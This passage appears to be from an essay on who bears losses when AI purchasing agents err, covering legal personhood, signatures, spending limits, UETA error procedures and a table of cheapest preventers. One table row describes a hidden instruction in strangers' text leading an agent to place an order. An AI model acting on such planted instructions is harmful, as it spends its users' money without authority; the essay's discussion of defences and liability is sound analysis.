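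Shruti Rajagopalan disputes the need for legal personhood in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An entity run by AIs would have owners but might have no such officeholder. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise conclude that attributing an AI's conduct to people already achieves in practice what personhood is supposed to achieve. They seem right about an order like the developer's. An A-corp would be more useful when nobody can tell whose agent acted, but the owners of such agents are the least likely to register.

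### When should a valid signature move the loss?

Lawyers were arguing about who should bear the loss from a misused signature before AI agents existed. Froomkin (1998), in *Article 2B as Legal Software for Electronic Contracting*, questioned proposed US rules that would have made consumers liable when others fraudulently used their digital signatures. Credit card law instead caps consumers' liability for fraud at $50, which leaves most of the losses with businesses that can watch for suspicious patterns across millions of accounts.

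A sensible rule is that a signature should shift a loss only if it addresses the risk that caused the loss. If the seller claims the order was for $400,000 and the developer insists it was for $4,000, a valid signature on the larger amount should settle the dispute. But if the developer admits the amount and says the agent made a mistake, the signature should not affect who bears the loss.

A signed spending limit directly addresses the risk of an excessive order. If the seller could see a $5,000 limit and accepted the $400,000 order anyway, the seller should bear the loss. If only a payment company saw the limit, as can happen under AP2, that company should bear the loss for letting the charge through. If the agent orders $4,500 of the wrong capacity, the developer should pay, because the order is within the limit and the grant was meant to let the seller rely on orders of that size.

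UETA already places the loss on a party that skips an agreed procedure for detecting errors, if following it would have caught the error. If the other party followed the procedure, it can avoid the effect of the erroneous record.

Without an agreed check, courts could ask who might have prevented the error most cheaply. Suppose one order in 10,000 contains a mistake like this one, and each mistake wastes $50,000 of capacity. The average loss is $5 per order, so having a person check every order at $6 each would cost more than it saved. Perhaps one order in 100 might be more than ten times the customer's usual size. Checking only those would cost six cents per order, averaged over all orders, and would catch most mistakes of this kind.

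The answer changes with the cause:

| What went wrong | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The agent confused cents with dollars | The operator, by asking for confirmation of unusually large orders |
| The user typed the wrong amount | The user |
| The order form didn't state the currency unit | The seller |
| The model repeatedly makes the same error for many customers | The model provider |
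| A hidden instruction led the agent to place the order | The operator, by keeping payment tools away from an agent that reads strangers' text |

This approach requires evidence about the cause, and the operator usually has most of it. If the operator kept no usable log, it would be reasonable to presume that the operator could have prevented the error. Otherwise operators would benefit from keeping poor records.

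When the developer runs the agent on a laptop, the developer is also the operator and should normally pay. But it also matters whether the seller could have prevented the loss. Sending an automatic email to confirm a $400,000 order costs almost nothing, and a seller that didn't check an order a hundred times larger than usual has a weak claim to the full price. If the developer cancels within the hour, it is probably fairest for the developer to pay for any capacity already used and the cost of releasing the rest.
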